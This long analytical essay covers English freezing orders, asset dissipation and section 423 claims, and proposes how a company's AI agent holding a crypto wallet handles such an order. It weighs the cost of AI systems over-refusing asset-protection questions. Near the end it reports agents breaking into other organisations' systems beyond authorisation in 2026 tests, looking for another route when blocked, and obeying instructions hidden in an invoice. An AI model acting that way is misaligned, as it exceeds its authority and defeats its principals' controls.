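Some requests would make the same system part of a breach, most clearly a request to prepare a list that omits a wallet the respondent knows they must disclose. The respondent is in contempt for the omission and, like Darby, can face a separate charge for confirming a statement they know to be false. A false affidavit can also be perjury, which carries up to seven years in prison.

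Inventing an owner has the same effect. If a director asks the agent to write a backdated agreement showing that the ether belongs to a cousin, an agent that complied would be producing false evidence, much like the sham contract that Steffensen showed his broker. If the cousin really had a claim to the coins, the agent could collect the genuine documents and help the company explain the dispute in its affidavit.

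A director might instead suggest moving the ether before swearing the affidavit, so that the list is accurate when sworn. The transfer could itself breach the order, and the company would still have to list the ether if the recipient held it on the company's behalf. Even a lawful payment can make the list misleading if the company conceals it to disguise what it owned when the order arrived.

An accountant or a provider's employee who knowingly gave any of this help would risk contempt as a third party.

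### A user who asks whether an asset counts

Suppose a director of Company R asks an AI system whether the company must list coins in a subsidiary's wallet. The director could be preparing to hide them, but respondents need to ask such questions to comply, and refusing to answer could make the company's list less accurate.

Company R should ordinarily list its shares in the subsidiary, not the coins. But if Company R's agent signs the wallet's transfers, the control test may cover the coins. The director could then list them and explain why the company disputes that they are its assets. This gives the applicant information it may not be entitled to, so a company with a good reason to object should get legal advice or ask the court before the deadline.

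A wrong answer from an AI system would not excuse the director, although a misunderstanding or an ambiguity in the order can reduce the penalty, according to *ADM International v Grain House*, a 2024 Court of Appeal decision that Mellor cites. The system should therefore state its doubts instead of giving the director the answer they seem to want.

If the director next asks how to alter the records so that the coins look like the subsidiary's, the system should refuse. It can still help the director work out who really owns them.

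### A wallet that the principal left out

A harder case arises when a director asks Company R's agent to format an affidavit that lists the two bank accounts but not the ether. The agent has the key to the wallet, so it can tell that the list is incomplete.

The director may have forgotten the wallet, or may plan to claim the privilege against self-incrimination in a separate letter, so the agent should point out the omission and ask about it. If the director confirms that the company owns the ether and still wants an affidavit that appears complete, the agent should not prepare it, even with vaguer wording that conceals the gap. The agent can keep paying wages under the business exception, since that does not help the director present a false list of assets.

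It is less clear whether the agent should tell the applicant. If it doesn't, the applicant might never learn of the wallet, and the ether could disappear. But the agent may be wrong about who owns the ether, or a forged message may have convinced it that an order exists. By the time anyone discovered the mistake, the applicant would already have the company's confidential information.

English solicitors face a similar conflict. They must not help a client mislead the court, and must stop acting if the client insists. But they usually cannot reveal the client's confidential information to the other side without permission. An AI agent has less reliable information and no professional training or regulator, so it has a weaker case for disclosing such information on its own. It would do better to refuse the task and, if the company has authorised it to contact them, tell another director or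 the company's solicitor.

The agent should also keep a record of its warning. If the director swears the affidavit anyway and later claims to have forgotten the wallet, the applicant may be able to obtain the record and show that the agent had reminded the director.

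## Lawful asset protection and dissipation before an order

A director who leaves the ether off Company R's sworn list of assets disobeys a court. If the same director had told the agent to move the ether a month earlier, before any judge was involved, there would have been no order to disobey. People are also allowed to arrange their affairs so that a future claim costs them less. A surgeon buys insurance, a builder trades through a limited company, and a grandmother puts her savings into a trust for her family. An AI system asked to move or protect assets therefore can't decide whether to help only by checking for an order.

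English courts can freeze assets if there is a real risk that the respondent will dissipate them, and they can undo some transfers the respondent has already made.

### The test for a risk of dissipation

Popplewell J set out the usual principles in *Fundo Soberano de Angola v dos Santos* (2018). Angola's sovereign wealth fund had accused its former chairman, José Filomeno dos Santos, and others of a dishonest conspiracy. Dos Santos is the half-brother of Isabel dos Santos, whose own case concerned the merits test. Popplewell J defined dissipation as putting assets out of reach of a judgment by concealing or transferring them. An applicant must show a real risk, judged objectively, that a future judgment will go unpaid because of unjustified dissipation. He discharged the order, as One Essex Court's *Commercial Court discharges $3 billion freezing order* reports.

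The Court of Appeal adopted his summary the next year. The other principles, as listed by Haddon-Cave (2019), in *Lakatamia Shipping Company Limited v Toshiko Morimoto*, are roughly these:

- The applicant needs solid evidence. Inference or general assertion is not enough.
- The applicant must prove the risk separately against each respondent.
- An arguable case that the respondent has been dishonest does not prove the risk. The judge must ask whether that particular dishonesty suggests that the respondent may dissipate assets.
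- A history of using offshore companies is relevant but does not prove the risk either, because people also use them for tax planning, privacy and limited liability.
- A respondent may go on handling assets as they always have, provided that this is legitimate, even if it makes a judgment harder to enforce.
- The judge considers all the facts together.

A "real" risk is one that is "more than fanciful", according to the Court of Appeal decision that Dougherty, Clerk and Mackenzie quote in the 2TG handbook. The applicant need not show that dissipation is more likely than not.

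The principle about existing habits matters most to a company with an AI agent. Suppose Company R's agent has moved each day's takings to Singapore for two years because interest rates are higher there. Continuing the transfers is not dissipation, although they leave less money in London. If a judge stopped them, the applicant would gain a kind of security that the company's other creditors lack. But if the agent starts these transfers in the week a letter of claim arrives, the company will have to explain the change.

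Judges consider how easily a respondent's assets can move, and one gave weight to the speed of transfers in a 2022 cryptoasset case. An applicant might also argue, then, that Company R is risky simply because its agent can empty a wallet in seconds. But anyone who holds ether can move it quickly, so the applicant still needs some reason to think that this company would do so without justification.

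#### When past conduct proves the risk

*Morimoto* concerned the mother of Nobu Su, the businessman whose Monaco villas were sold in 2015. Lakatamia alleged that she had helped him put the proceeds beyond its reach, and in February 2019 a judge froze her assets. He changed his mind after she filed evidence two months later. He accepted that Lakatamia had an arguable case against her, but she was 86 and likely to stay in Taipei, and nothing suggested that a judgment would be hard to enforce in Taiwan.

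The Court of Appeal disagreed. Haddon-Cave LJ held that if there is a good arguable case that a respondent has already wronged the applicant in a way relevant to dissipation, that is powerful evidence of a risk that they will dissipate assets, and the applicant may not need much more. Here the respondent had allegedly helped to defeat an earlier freezing order, and it was common sense that she might protect her own money in the same way.

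Other bad behaviour proves much less. In *Holyoake v Candy* (2017), the claimant said the defendants had threatened and coerced him, but the alleged threats had nothing to do with hiding their own assets. The Court of Appeal set the injunction aside. Hausfeld's *Freezing injunctions* describes a billionaire who bought £19 million of chips at a London casino with cheques that bounced. He agreed to pay £16.54 million in instalments, and the casino later sought a freezing order to enforce its judgment. The courts refused, so even a large unpaid debt does not by itself show that the debtor is hiding assets.

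A respondent's words can be powerful evidence if they are authentic. The law firm Stewarts describes a 2025 appeal in *Mold Investments v Holloway*, where a witness said he had warned the defendants by WhatsApp that a claim was coming. He produced replies suggesting they intended to dissipate their assets, but the defendants called the messages forgeries. A director's instruction to an AI agent to "get this out before they sue" could be just as damaging, and would raise the same question of who wrote it.

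### Undoing a transfer under section 423

A freezing order does not recover assets that have already gone. For these, a claimant can use section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986. The debtor must have entered into a transaction at an undervalue, meaning a gift or a deal in which they received significantly less than they gave. Their purpose must have been to put assets beyond the reach of someone who is making a claim against them, or "may at some time make" one, or to otherwise prejudice that person's interests. The section can apply even if no claim exists yet and the debtor is solvent. Roman law had a similar remedy, and section 423 descends from an English statute of 1571.

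The leading case concerned Ahmad El-Husseini, a Lebanese businessman who had personally guaranteed his companies' debts to Invest Bank in the United Arab Emirates. The bank obtained judgments against him for about £20 million, then found that between 2016 and 2018 he had arranged transfers of shares, money and property to his family. One London house, worth about £4.5 million, had belonged to a Jersey company whose shares he owned. On the facts the courts assumed for the appeal, he made the company transfer the house to his son Ziad for nothing.

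Two of the sons argued that section 423 could not apply because the house belonged to the company, not their father. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *El-Husseiny and another (Appellants) v Invest Bank PSC (Respondent)* (Rose and Richards, 2025). The Act defines a transaction to include any gift, agreement or arrangement, and does not require the debtor to own the asset. Giving away the house made the father's shares less valuable, which left less for the bank to enforce against. The same reasoning would apply if Company R had its agent transfer all the coins in a subsidiary's wallet to a director's cousin, even though a freezing order against Company R would not ordinarily cover those coins.

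By then the bank had already lost after a four-week trial. Calver (2024), in *Invest Bank v El-Husseini and others*, dismissed every claim because the bank had not proved that El-Husseini acted for the forbidden purpose. The purpose is what the debtor actually aimed to achieve, so a debtor who foresees that a gift will leave less for creditors does not necessarily make it for that reason. The claimant must prove the forbidden purpose separately for each transfer. It need not be the debtor's only purpose, but a low price is not enough to prove it.

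El-Husseini took no part in the trial, but Calver J declined to assume the worst about him. Wilberforce Chambers' *Invest Bank P.S.C. v El-Husseini & Ors* (2024) adds that he had talked to his financial advisers about "asset protection purposes", and that the judge accepted evidence that the phrase has no single meaning. One disputed transfer went into a family trust he had set up on 4 April 2017, two days before a change in British tax rules. The judge found that the trustee had no reason to suspect anything other than tax and estate planning.

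Someone who receives the asset may have to give it back even if they knew nothing of the debtor's purpose. The bank never alleged that Ziad was dishonest. The law is less settled for a person who helped with the transfer but gained nothing from it. XXIV Old Buildings' *El-Husseiny v Invest Bank PSC*, a note from the chambers that represented the sons, cites conflicting High Court decisions on whether a judge can order such a person to pay. A software provider that only carried out a customer's transfer could rely on the decision in favour of helpers, especially if it did not know why the customer was making the transfer.

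Section 423 does not cover everything a debtor might do to frustrate a creditor. In *Delaney v Chen* (2010), two debtors sold their home and took back a 21-year lease, partly to make a judgment harder to enforce. The claim failed because the price and the lease together were worth as much as the home. Section 423 also does not apply to a debtor who drinks his valuable wine to keep it from his creditors, because he has given nothing to anyone else.

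If the debtor later goes bankrupt or into liquidation, other sections of the Act let the person handling the insolvency challenge recent gifts without proving the debtor's purpose. They can challenge gifts going back two years for a company and up to five for an individual.

### The American badges of fraud

Most American states have adopted the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act or the older model law that it amended. A creditor can have a transfer set aside if the debtor made it with actual intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" any creditor. Debtors seldom admit this intent, so the Act lists 11 facts, known as badges of fraud, from which a court may infer it. They include a transfer to a relative or other insider, concealment, a recent lawsuit or threat of one, the transfer of nearly everything the debtor owns, and a price well below the asset's value. Another is that the debtor kept control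 of the asset after transferring it.

The idea comes from *Twyne's Case* (1601), decided under the English statute of 1571. A farmer named Pierce owed money to two men. While one was suing him, he secretly signed over all his goods to the other, Twyne, but kept the sheep and went on shearing and selling them as his own. The court inferred fraud from these facts, although Pierce did owe Twyne the money.

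No single badge of fraud is conclusive, and honest transfers can have several. For example, a father who gives his daughter money for a house has made a transfer to an insider for nothing in return. The Act also lets an existing creditor challenge a transfer without proving bad intent if the debtor did not receive reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent or became insolvent as a result. An English creditor in that position would have to prove the debtor's purpose or wait for a formal insolvency.

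### Voidable, wrongful, criminal or contemptuous

Whether a transfer is voidable does not depend on whether anyone deserves punishment for it. Niekirk points out in *Transactions Defrauding Creditors* that section 423 has "defrauding creditors" in its title but does not mention fraud or dishonesty in its text.

| | What the claimant or prosecutor must show | Must an order already exist? | Usual consequence |
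|---|---|---|---|
| Voidable transfer | Undervalue, and a purpose of defeating a claimant | No | The court reverses it or orders compensation |
| Civil wrong, such as conspiracy | An unlawful act, an intention to injure, and loss | No, though breach of an order is often the unlawful act | Damages |
| Crime | Usually dishonesty or an intent to defraud | No | A fine or prison |
| Contempt of court | Breach of an order, or deliberate obstruction of it | Ordinarily yes | A fine, seizure of assets or prison |

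A single transfer can fall into more than one of these categories. If a company goes into liquidation, a director who gave away its property in the previous five years can go to prison for up to two years, unless the director proves there was no intent to defraud creditors. The gift may also be voidable, so the liquidator could try to recover the property.

The Marex tort, which Lakatamia tried to use against the lawyer Arnaud Zabaldano, comes from a dispute over money allegedly moved before any freezing order. In July 2013 a judge sent the parties a draft of his judgment in favour of Marex, a London broker, against two companies owned by Carlos Sevilleja. Marex alleged that Sevilleja then moved more than $9.5 million out of the companies' London accounts in the weeks before Marex obtained a freezing order. He could not be in contempt for transfers made before the order, but in 2017 another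 judge held that Marex had a good arguable claim against him for knowingly inducing the companies to violate its rights under the judgment.

### Whether an AI system should refuse

Suppose a user expects to be sued and asks an AI system to move assets so that the claimant will get nothing. The case for refusing runs as follows:

1. The transfer would deprive the claimant of money that a court may decide they are owed.
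2. The claimant may be unable to reverse it, because a section 423 claim can take years and the assets may be gone by the end.
3. Anyone who knowingly helps with the transfer is partly responsible for that loss.
4. In some cases the system can recognise what the user is trying to do.
5. Refusing deprives the user of nothing they are entitled to.
6. In those cases, the system should therefore refuse.

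Believing that a claim is nonsense does not explain why the user needs to put the assets out of reach before the case is decided. The user might say that the claimant would lose nothing, but if the claim really is nonsense, the court will probably dismiss it and the user will keep the assets anyway. Expecting to win is a reason to defend the case, perhaps with money set aside for lawyers.

It is much less certain that the system can recognise the user's purpose. Invest Bank had four weeks of hearings, expert witnesses and years of documents, and still could not prove what El-Husseini intended. An AI system may have only a few sentences from someone it knows nothing about. A request to put a house in a spouse's name could come from a debtor evading creditors or from a couple following their accountant's advice.

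A user's own statement can remove most of this uncertainty. If someone writes "my supplier is about to sue and I want her to find the account empty", the system has better evidence of purpose than Calver J had. A system can also reasonably refuse on much weaker evidence than a court would need, because a judge who finds the forbidden purpose can take property away from the family, while a user whose task is declined can still explain or ask a lawyer. But the system shouldn't treat the word "protection" as an admission of that purpose when an experienced judge would not.

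#### The cost of refusing too often

People who cannot afford lawyers lose the most if AI systems refuse every question about asset protection, because wealthy people will get the answers elsewhere. Someone without a lawyer may need to know whether forming a company would protect their home if a new business fails, or whether they can open a separate account before leaving a violent partner.

Even a fairly accurate system would refuse many honest users if dishonest ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 people who ask about family trusts are trying to defeat a known creditor, and that a system refuses 90% of those 20 and 5% of everyone else. It would refuse 18 dishonest users and 49 honest ones. The subject of a question alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse it.

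This is a strong objection to refusing on vague suspicion. It is much weaker against refusing someone who has said they intend to defeat a creditor, because the refusal doesn't deprive them of any lawful advice. The system can still explain how section 423 works, what a judge might do and how to negotiate or defend the claim.

#### What lawyers may do

Lawyers routinely advise clients on protecting assets, and much of this advice is proper, but professional rules limit what help they can give. English solicitors must uphold the rule of law and act with integrity, and they must not mislead others or be complicit in a client's doing so. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(d) forbids lawyers to assist in conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent, but lets them discuss the legal consequences of any course of action a client proposes.

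The American rules are looser than they first appear because they define fraud as conduct that is fraudulent under the applicable law and has a purpose to deceive. A debtor who openly gives a house to his brother may be hindering his creditors without deceiving anyone, so lawyers can argue that helping him is permitted even if a court could later undo the gift. An AI company that copied these rules exactly would allow some transfers that are wrong according to the argument above.

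English law is stricter about confidentiality. One Essex Court's *Invest Banks high profile section 423 claim dismissed by the Commercial Court* reports that Calver J noted that the iniquity exception, which denies privilege to communications meant to further a fraud, also applies to section 423 transfers. If a client asks a lawyer for help with such a transfer, the claimant may be able to read their correspondence.

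Rule 1.2(d)'s distinction between discussing consequences and assisting is useful for AI systems. A chatbot that explains when a court can reverse a gift does what a textbook does. An agent that holds Company R's key and sends the ether is closer to Zabaldano, who paid out the money from his client account. The agent should need less evidence of a bad purpose to decline than the chatbot does, particularly because nobody can recall a completed blockchain transfer.

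Lawyers can test a client's story by checking identity documents, asking where money came from and insisting on seeing the letter of claim, and they answer to a regulator if they ignore what they find. An AI system can ask questions, but a dishonest user can make up the answers. The system should therefore be more willing than a lawyer to say that a large transfer needs independent advice, without accusing the user of anything.

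### Six requests

Timing, purpose, value and secrecy are more useful considered together than separately. None of the following users is subject to an order.

| Request | Claim expected? | Likely purpose | Value received | Secrecy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a family trust | None in sight | Inheritance or tax | None | None | Help |
| Form a company for a new business | None | Limiting future business risk | Shares | None | Help |
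| Buy liability insurance | Only possible future claims | Paying claims | Cover worth the premium | None | Help |
| Give property to a spouse | Yes, after a letter of claim | Doubtful | None | Varies | Ask first; refuse if the aim is to defeat the claim |
| Sell property at full price | Yes, during litigation | Often ordinary | Full | None | Usually help with the sale, but not with hiding the money |
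| Split coins among new wallets | Yes, the night before a hearing | Probably concealment | None | High | Refuse unless there is a convincing reason |

A user with no creditors to worry about may want to set up a family trust to provide for her grandchildren. The system can help her compare types of trust and prepare questions for a solicitor, and it should mention that section 423 also protects future claimants. In *Midland Bank v Wyatt* (1994), a businessman had signed a trust giving his share of the family home to his wife and daughters, put the document in a safe and carried on as if nothing had changed. When his business failed, the judge held that the trust was a sham and added that section 423 could apply to someone protecting assets from the unknown future creditors of a risky venture.

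Parliament created limited companies so that people could take business risks without staking everything they own. An investor who puts £20,000 into a new company gets shares of roughly that value. The system should explain that the company won't protect its owner from debts the owner has personally guaranteed. El-Husseini came to owe the bank £20 million through such a guarantee. A request to move an existing business into a new company and leave its debts behind is much closer to the transfers that section 423 can undo.

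A request for help with liability insurance is the easiest to grant, because the insurance increases the money available to pay a successful claimant. The user must answer the insurer's questions honestly. If the user received a letter of claim last week, the system should not help hide it from the insurer.

A man receives a letter claiming £300,000 and asks an AI system to draft a document transferring his flat to his wife. The gift is at an undervalue, so only his purpose is in doubt. In America it would also have at least three badges of fraud. The system should ask why he is making the gift now. If the couple agreed on the transfer months ago as part of a divorce settlement, he may have a good answer and should take the earlier documents to a solicitor. If he says he wants to keep the flat from the claimant, the system should not draft the document. It can tell him that his wife may have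 to give the flat back even if she knew nothing about the letter.

Company R is defending a lawsuit and wants to sell an office for its market price of £400,000. The sale would not change the total value of the company's assets, and *Delaney* suggests that section 423 would not apply. Businesses also have to keep trading during litigation. But cash is easier to move than an office, so the claimant may cite the sale as evidence of a risk of dissipation. The company should therefore keep the valuation and a record of where the money went. If a director says the sale is meant to put the money beyond the claimant's reach, the AI system has reason to refuse, even though a court might not set the sale aside.

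At 11 p.m. a director tells Company R's agent to divide the company's ether among 50 new wallets, because a judge will hear the application for a freezing order at 10 the next morning. Section 423 hardly applies, since the company is giving nothing to anyone else, and there is no order to breach yet. But concealment is one of the two forms of dissipation in Popplewell J's definition, and it is hard to think of another reason to use 50 wallets the night before the hearing. The agent should refuse. If the director says that someone has stolen the key, the agent could move all the ether to one new wallet and send the address to the company's solicitor, which would keep the ether safe without hiding it.

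## How an AI agent should act on a freezing order

When Company R's agent refuses to scatter the ether among 50 wallets, no law requires it to refuse, because legal duties fall only on people and companies. Legal scholars disagree about whether developers should also build agents that obey the law themselves.

### Law-following agents or liability alone

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal instructions and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. A henchman in charge of Company R's wallet would weigh £300,000 of ether against the likely fine and the chance that anyone could prove a breach. A law-following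 agent would refuse to make the transfer because the order forbids it.

O'Keefe and colleagues think that software able to do a human agent's work should have the same limit the law places on other agents. In American law, a human agent has to obey only lawful instructions. States charter companies only for lawful purposes, and a director who deliberately makes a company break the law violates a duty to it. O'Keefe and colleagues would also impose legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. That would require a change in the law, but developers can already build agents that refuse illegal transfers.

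They accept that an agent may sometimes have to take a legal risk, and they don't claim that it must obey every law perfectly. They are most confident about agents that exercise government power and unsure when the law should require such a design in the private sector, where Company R's agent operates.

The alternative is to leave the agent's design alone and hold principals and providers liable for what it does. Scholars debated this at a Cambridge workshop in August 2025, summarised in Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Anat Lior compared an AI agent's principal to an employer, who is liable for what staff do at work. Mihailis Diamantis drew on the rules that make companies liable for wrongdoing, and Paul Weitzel pointed out that markets and existing law already constrain companies that use AI. Daniel Schwarcz was more sceptical, arguing that insurers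 will pay many of the claims and that insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies improve their security.

O'Keefe and colleagues mention another weakness of liability, which matters more for freezing orders. A defendant with no assets has little to fear from a fine or damages, and a respondent who defeats a freezing order may have no assets left, at least on paper. The court can still send directors to prison, but that does not always produce the money. Nobu Su received a 21-month sentence for contempt and has never voluntarily paid Lakatamia. An agent that refuses the transfer keeps the assets where the applicant can enforce against them. O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as an addition to liability, and the two work well together for freezing orders because the threat of contempt gives an honest company a reason to choose an agent that refuses.

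### Objections to agents that follow the law

An agent may misread the law. At the workshop, Neel Guha noted that a model's results on a test of legal reasoning may reveal little about how it would perform in another jurisdiction. Katie Atkinson warned that published judgments often leave out part of the court's reasoning, which limits what a model can learn from them. Daniel Linna added that even large law firms' court filings often contain errors. Models have improved quickly, though. Lawfare reports that a 2022 model earned no better than a B in law school exams, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But an exam does not test whether a model can judge if paying a particular supplier early is "proper".

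O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an agent can consult a lawyer in hard cases, though one that asked about every legal question would be too slow to be useful. Consulting a lawyer about freezing orders would rarely slow an agent down, because most companies never receive one. They also suggest that an agent could decide unclear points by predicting what a court would do, as long as the prediction leaves out the chance of bribing a judge or hiding evidence. Company R's agent should therefore consider whether a judge who knew all the facts would allow a payment, and disregard how likely the applicant is to find out.

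If thousands of companies use agents built on the same model, the agents may all misread the business exception in the same way, whereas human bookkeepers would make different mistakes. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns more generally that advanced agents could make legal doctrine centralised and brittle.

Jakob Merane objects that automatic compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people resent even when they approve of the law. Speed cameras are the usual example. Legislators may also have written a rule expecting the authorities to enforce it only occasionally. This is a good objection to an agent that polices its user's every minor infringement. It is a weaker objection to an agent that obeys a freezing order, because a judge has chosen this respondent and this sum and expects full compliance. It becomes strong again if the agent goes beyond the order, for example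 by freezing everything the company owns after a hearing at which the company was absent.

Users may also feel that they have lost a loyal assistant. Claire Boine and Sebastian Benthall led a discussion of whether AI systems should have fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that trustees and lawyers owe. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots have the features that traditionally justify such duties. But a fiduciary's loyalty has never included breaking the law for a client, so Company R loses nothing it could have demanded from a solicitor. Benthall would have agents balance duties to a network of people instead of serving one principal. That would be worse for Company R, because its own agent might weigh the applicant's interests against the company's on every payment. An agent that refuses forbidden transfers and otherwise works for the company is more predictable.

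Thomas Burri worried that talk of agents' duties deflects attention from the developers. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and principals should also have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. Under English contempt law, a company already can't escape liability by showing that it told its managers to comply, so it is unlikely to escape by showing that it bought an agent advertised as law-abiding.

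### What developers' rules have said

The large AI developers publish rules for their models' behaviour, and O'Keefe and colleagues quote two early versions. In its 2023 constitution, Anthropic told its Claude models to prefer the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI required its models to comply with applicable laws, and not to produce illegal content or take illegal actions directly. Neither passage mentions court orders. Both are now mainly of historical interest, because developers revise these documents often and Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues also found it unclear how well the companies' deployed systems followed the law.

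A general rule against illegal acts is not enough to make an AI agent comply with a freezing order. Moving your own ether is normally lawful, but the order makes it unlawful for Company R, and the order was not in the model's training data. The agent needs to notice the order, recognise that it applies to Company R and check each payment against its terms. Whoever sets up the agent has to make sure it can do this.

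### A procedure for the respondent's agent

No court or regulator appears to have set rules for how an AI agent should handle a freezing order. The nine steps below are a proposal based on the terms of the English model order and written for a respondent's agent, such as Company R's.

#### 1. Recognise a possible order

The agent should flag any document that might restrict its principal's assets. Signs include a claim number, a judge's name and a penal notice. Searching only for the model order's wording could miss some orders. The order in *Lakhany v Hasan*, for example, did not follow the model, which Walden-Smith said created difficulties. The agent should also flag any message from a supplier's agent that mentions a freeze.

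If the agent misses a freezing order, it will keep making payments, but if it treats every debt collector's letter as an order, staff will soon ignore its warnings. It can flag a possible order on weak evidence, because a person can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but it should require stronger evidence before holding payments.

#### 2. Hold the affected transfers briefly

While nobody knows whether the order is genuine, the agent should hold only the transfers that a genuine order would or might forbid. These include moving coins between wallets, swapping them and making large payments to new recipients. Otherwise the ether could be gone before anyone has read the order, but if the agent held every transfer, anyone who can write a convincing email could close the business for a day.

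The hold needs a deadline that leaves time for someone to telephone the court, such as noon on the next working day. When the deadline passes, a named person should have to decide what happens to the transfers. If they went out automatically, a respondent could defeat the order by ignoring the telephone.

#### 3. Alert a responsible person

The agent should telephone or message someone with authority to act, and send them the order and a list of what it has held. An entry in a daily summary is too easy to miss. It is safer to alert two people, such as the finance director and the company's solicitor, in case one of them is trying to move the assets.

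Umang Bhatt and Holli Sargeant have studied "algorithmic resignation", in which software returns a decision to a human when it is uncertain. This can be overdone, because a director who receives 200 approval requests in a morning will approve them all without reading them.

A bank's agent should alert the bank's legal staff first. If it writes to the customer before blocking the account, it may prompt the withdrawal that the judge wanted to prevent.

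#### 4. Verify the order

Somebody then checks the order with the court and the applicant's lawyers, using contact details from an independent source. If the company skips this step, it may send money or a list of its assets to a thief. But a company that insists on a sealed copy before it does anything may breach a genuine order in the meantime.

#### 5. Match the names and assets

The agent compares the order with the company's registration number, accounts, wallets and subsidiaries. It has to read the definition of assets in each order. The Federal Court of Australia tells applicants that an order may cover all assets, one class of assets or only specific ones. One paragraph in *Lakhany* froze up to £850,000 "held in any bank account or financial institution" in the respondent's name, and those words do not naturally describe ether in a self-custodied wallet.

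An agent can miss coins that a friend holds on the company's instructions if it matches assets to the order too narrowly, or freeze a stranger's money if it matches too broadly. Matching by name alone is particularly risky because some surnames are very common in certain communities, whose members would be wrongly matched more often. Using company numbers, addresses and dates of birth avoids many of these mistakes. Sargeant raised a related concern at the workshop, that an agent might learn to refuse requests based on a proxy for sex or race.

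#### 6. Freeze only up to the maximum sum

Before each payment, the agent recalculates the free amount, since yesterday's figure may now be too high. If it freezes everything instead, Company R's foreign suppliers go unpaid for no legal reason. A small safety margin is sensible. For example, the company might tell the agent to stop at £1,020,000 so that a price fall during a transfer does not take the total below £1,000,000.

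#### 7. Allow the exceptions

An agent that ignores the exceptions to a freezing order can ruin a company that may still win its case. If it applies them too generously, it can treat almost any payment as ordinary business. It should make payments that are clearly permitted and refer doubtful ones to a lawyer.

An agent must also take the exceptions from the specific order it is dealing with. Peters & Peters, a London law firm, describes an order against a company called Fibula, which was appealing against a judgment. The judge kept the business exception so that the company could survive, but banned transfers to connected parties and required Fibula to report any payment over €7,000 on the day it was made. An agent that applied the usual exception would have breached this order the first time it paid more than €7,000 without reporting it that day.

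2TG explain that the standard exception for legal costs covers the respondent's costs in the applicant's case, not its other litigation. Where appropriate, a court should vary the order to let the respondent pay the genuine costs of an earlier lawsuit that has a reasonable prospect of success. If Company R is also suing a supplier, the agent should not pay the legal bills for that lawsuit until a lawyer has obtained the applicant's agreement or a variation of the order.

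#### 8. Record each decision

For every payment it makes or holds, the agent should record the time, the prices it used, the exception it relied on and who approved the decision. The company should store this record where neither the agent nor any director acting alone can alter it. Without the record, even an honest company may be unable to explain a mistake to the judge.

The agent should keep legal advice in a separate file from the payment log. If it copies the solicitor's advice into the log, the company may have to argue over which parts are privileged before the applicant can see the rest.

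#### 9. Release the assets when the order ends

The agent should treat the return date as a reminder to check the order's status. Under the Federal Court of Australia's practice note, an order made without notice should last only until the return date, as in England. But judges often continue the order at that hearing, so releasing the ether automatically on the return date could breach it. If nobody checks, the ether may stay frozen for months after the order has ended.

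Once someone has verified that the order is over, the agent should review the held payments one at a time to avoid repaying any urgent bill that someone has already paid by hand.

### Where the limits should sit

Writing this procedure into the agent's instructions may not be enough, though it is the simplest way to apply it. In *Capconvert*, Benjamin Brown relied on a written instruction, and his agent kept working. A language model may lose an instruction during a long task, or follow a contradictory one hidden in an invoice. A new instruction also won't reach a scheduled job that started last week or a second copy of the agent on another server. The agent may also look for another route when one is blocked. During tests reported in 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, going well beyond what anyone had authorised.

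The important limits should be set where the model cannot change them by producing text. Delegated authority to sign is safer than direct control of the wallet's key, because a separate program holds the key and the agent can only ask it to sign. That program applies fixed rules, such as a list of approved recipients and a limit on the day's total, which text in an invoice cannot override.

The wallet can also require two signatures, with a solicitor or custodian holding the second key. This gives a self-custodied wallet the intermediary it otherwise lacks. It is the only one of these limits that works against a dishonest director, who could have the signing program rewritten.

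The agent's bank credentials can allow it to prepare payments but not send them, or the bank can require a second approval for payments above a certain amount. The spending limit has to cover every account and every copy of the agent. Every scheduled job should pass through one queue that a person can pause, because people are likely to forget a job that runs elsewhere.

These changes would move the agent down to Level 1 on Mao and colleagues' scale, where it carries out approved types of transaction within strict limits and people decide the exceptions. Company R could let the agent work more freely at other times and switch it to Level 1 when an order arrives.

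Most of this has to be ready before the order arrives, because moving the ether to a safer wallet afterwards may breach it. The company should also test the switch by pausing the agent and confirming that a small payment fails. Limits can also be too strict. If one director has to approve every payment, none can go out at 6 a.m. while she is asleep.

### Company R's agent through one day

Suppose Company R has set up its agent so that a separate program holds the wallet key and regular wages are on a list of approved payments. The company's assets are still worth £1,200,000 in total, against the order's maximum sum of £1,000,000.

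**02:00.** The order arrives by email. The agent recognises it, messages the finance director and the solicitor, and checks the queue. It pauses a £50,000 swap of ether due at 03:00. The swap is smaller than the free amount, but a court might decide that the ether is in England, where the company may not touch it, and missing one trade costs little. The agent also pauses a £20,000 payment to a supplier, Rowan Ltd, because it suspects a connection with Company R: Rowan's owner has the same surname as one of Company R's directors.

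Nobody can safely verify the order until the court's listing office opens at 10:00.

At 06:00, payroll is due from the London account. The file contains £60,000 of wages, for the same people and amounts as last month, and an £8,000 director's bonus that has never appeared before. The agent pays the wages and holds the bonus. It can pay the wages without knowing whether the order is genuine, because the company owes them as usual if the order is forged, and the business exception allows them if it is genuine.

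The agent has to check that the order contains that exception. If a judge had left it out, the company could not use the London money, but it could still pay the £60,000 from Singapore because that sum is within the free amount. A person should approve the payment first, since this would be an unusual way to pay wages.

**07:00.** A director, who usually instructs the agent, tells it to send all the ether to an address it has never seen. The company has £1,140,000 after payroll, so slightly less than £140,000 is free. If the address belongs to an outsider, the transfer would leave £840,000, which is £160,000 below the maximum sum. The agent declines, shows the director the order and the calculation, and asks what the transfer is for.

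The director answers that the order is obviously a fake. He may be right, but a three-hour wait will settle that, and nobody can reverse the transfer if he is wrong. The agent tells the finance director and the solicitor about the instruction. If someone has taken over the director's account, a phone call to him will reveal it. The exchange has also changed the company's legal position, because a director has now read the order and the company can no longer plausibly say that only its software had received it.

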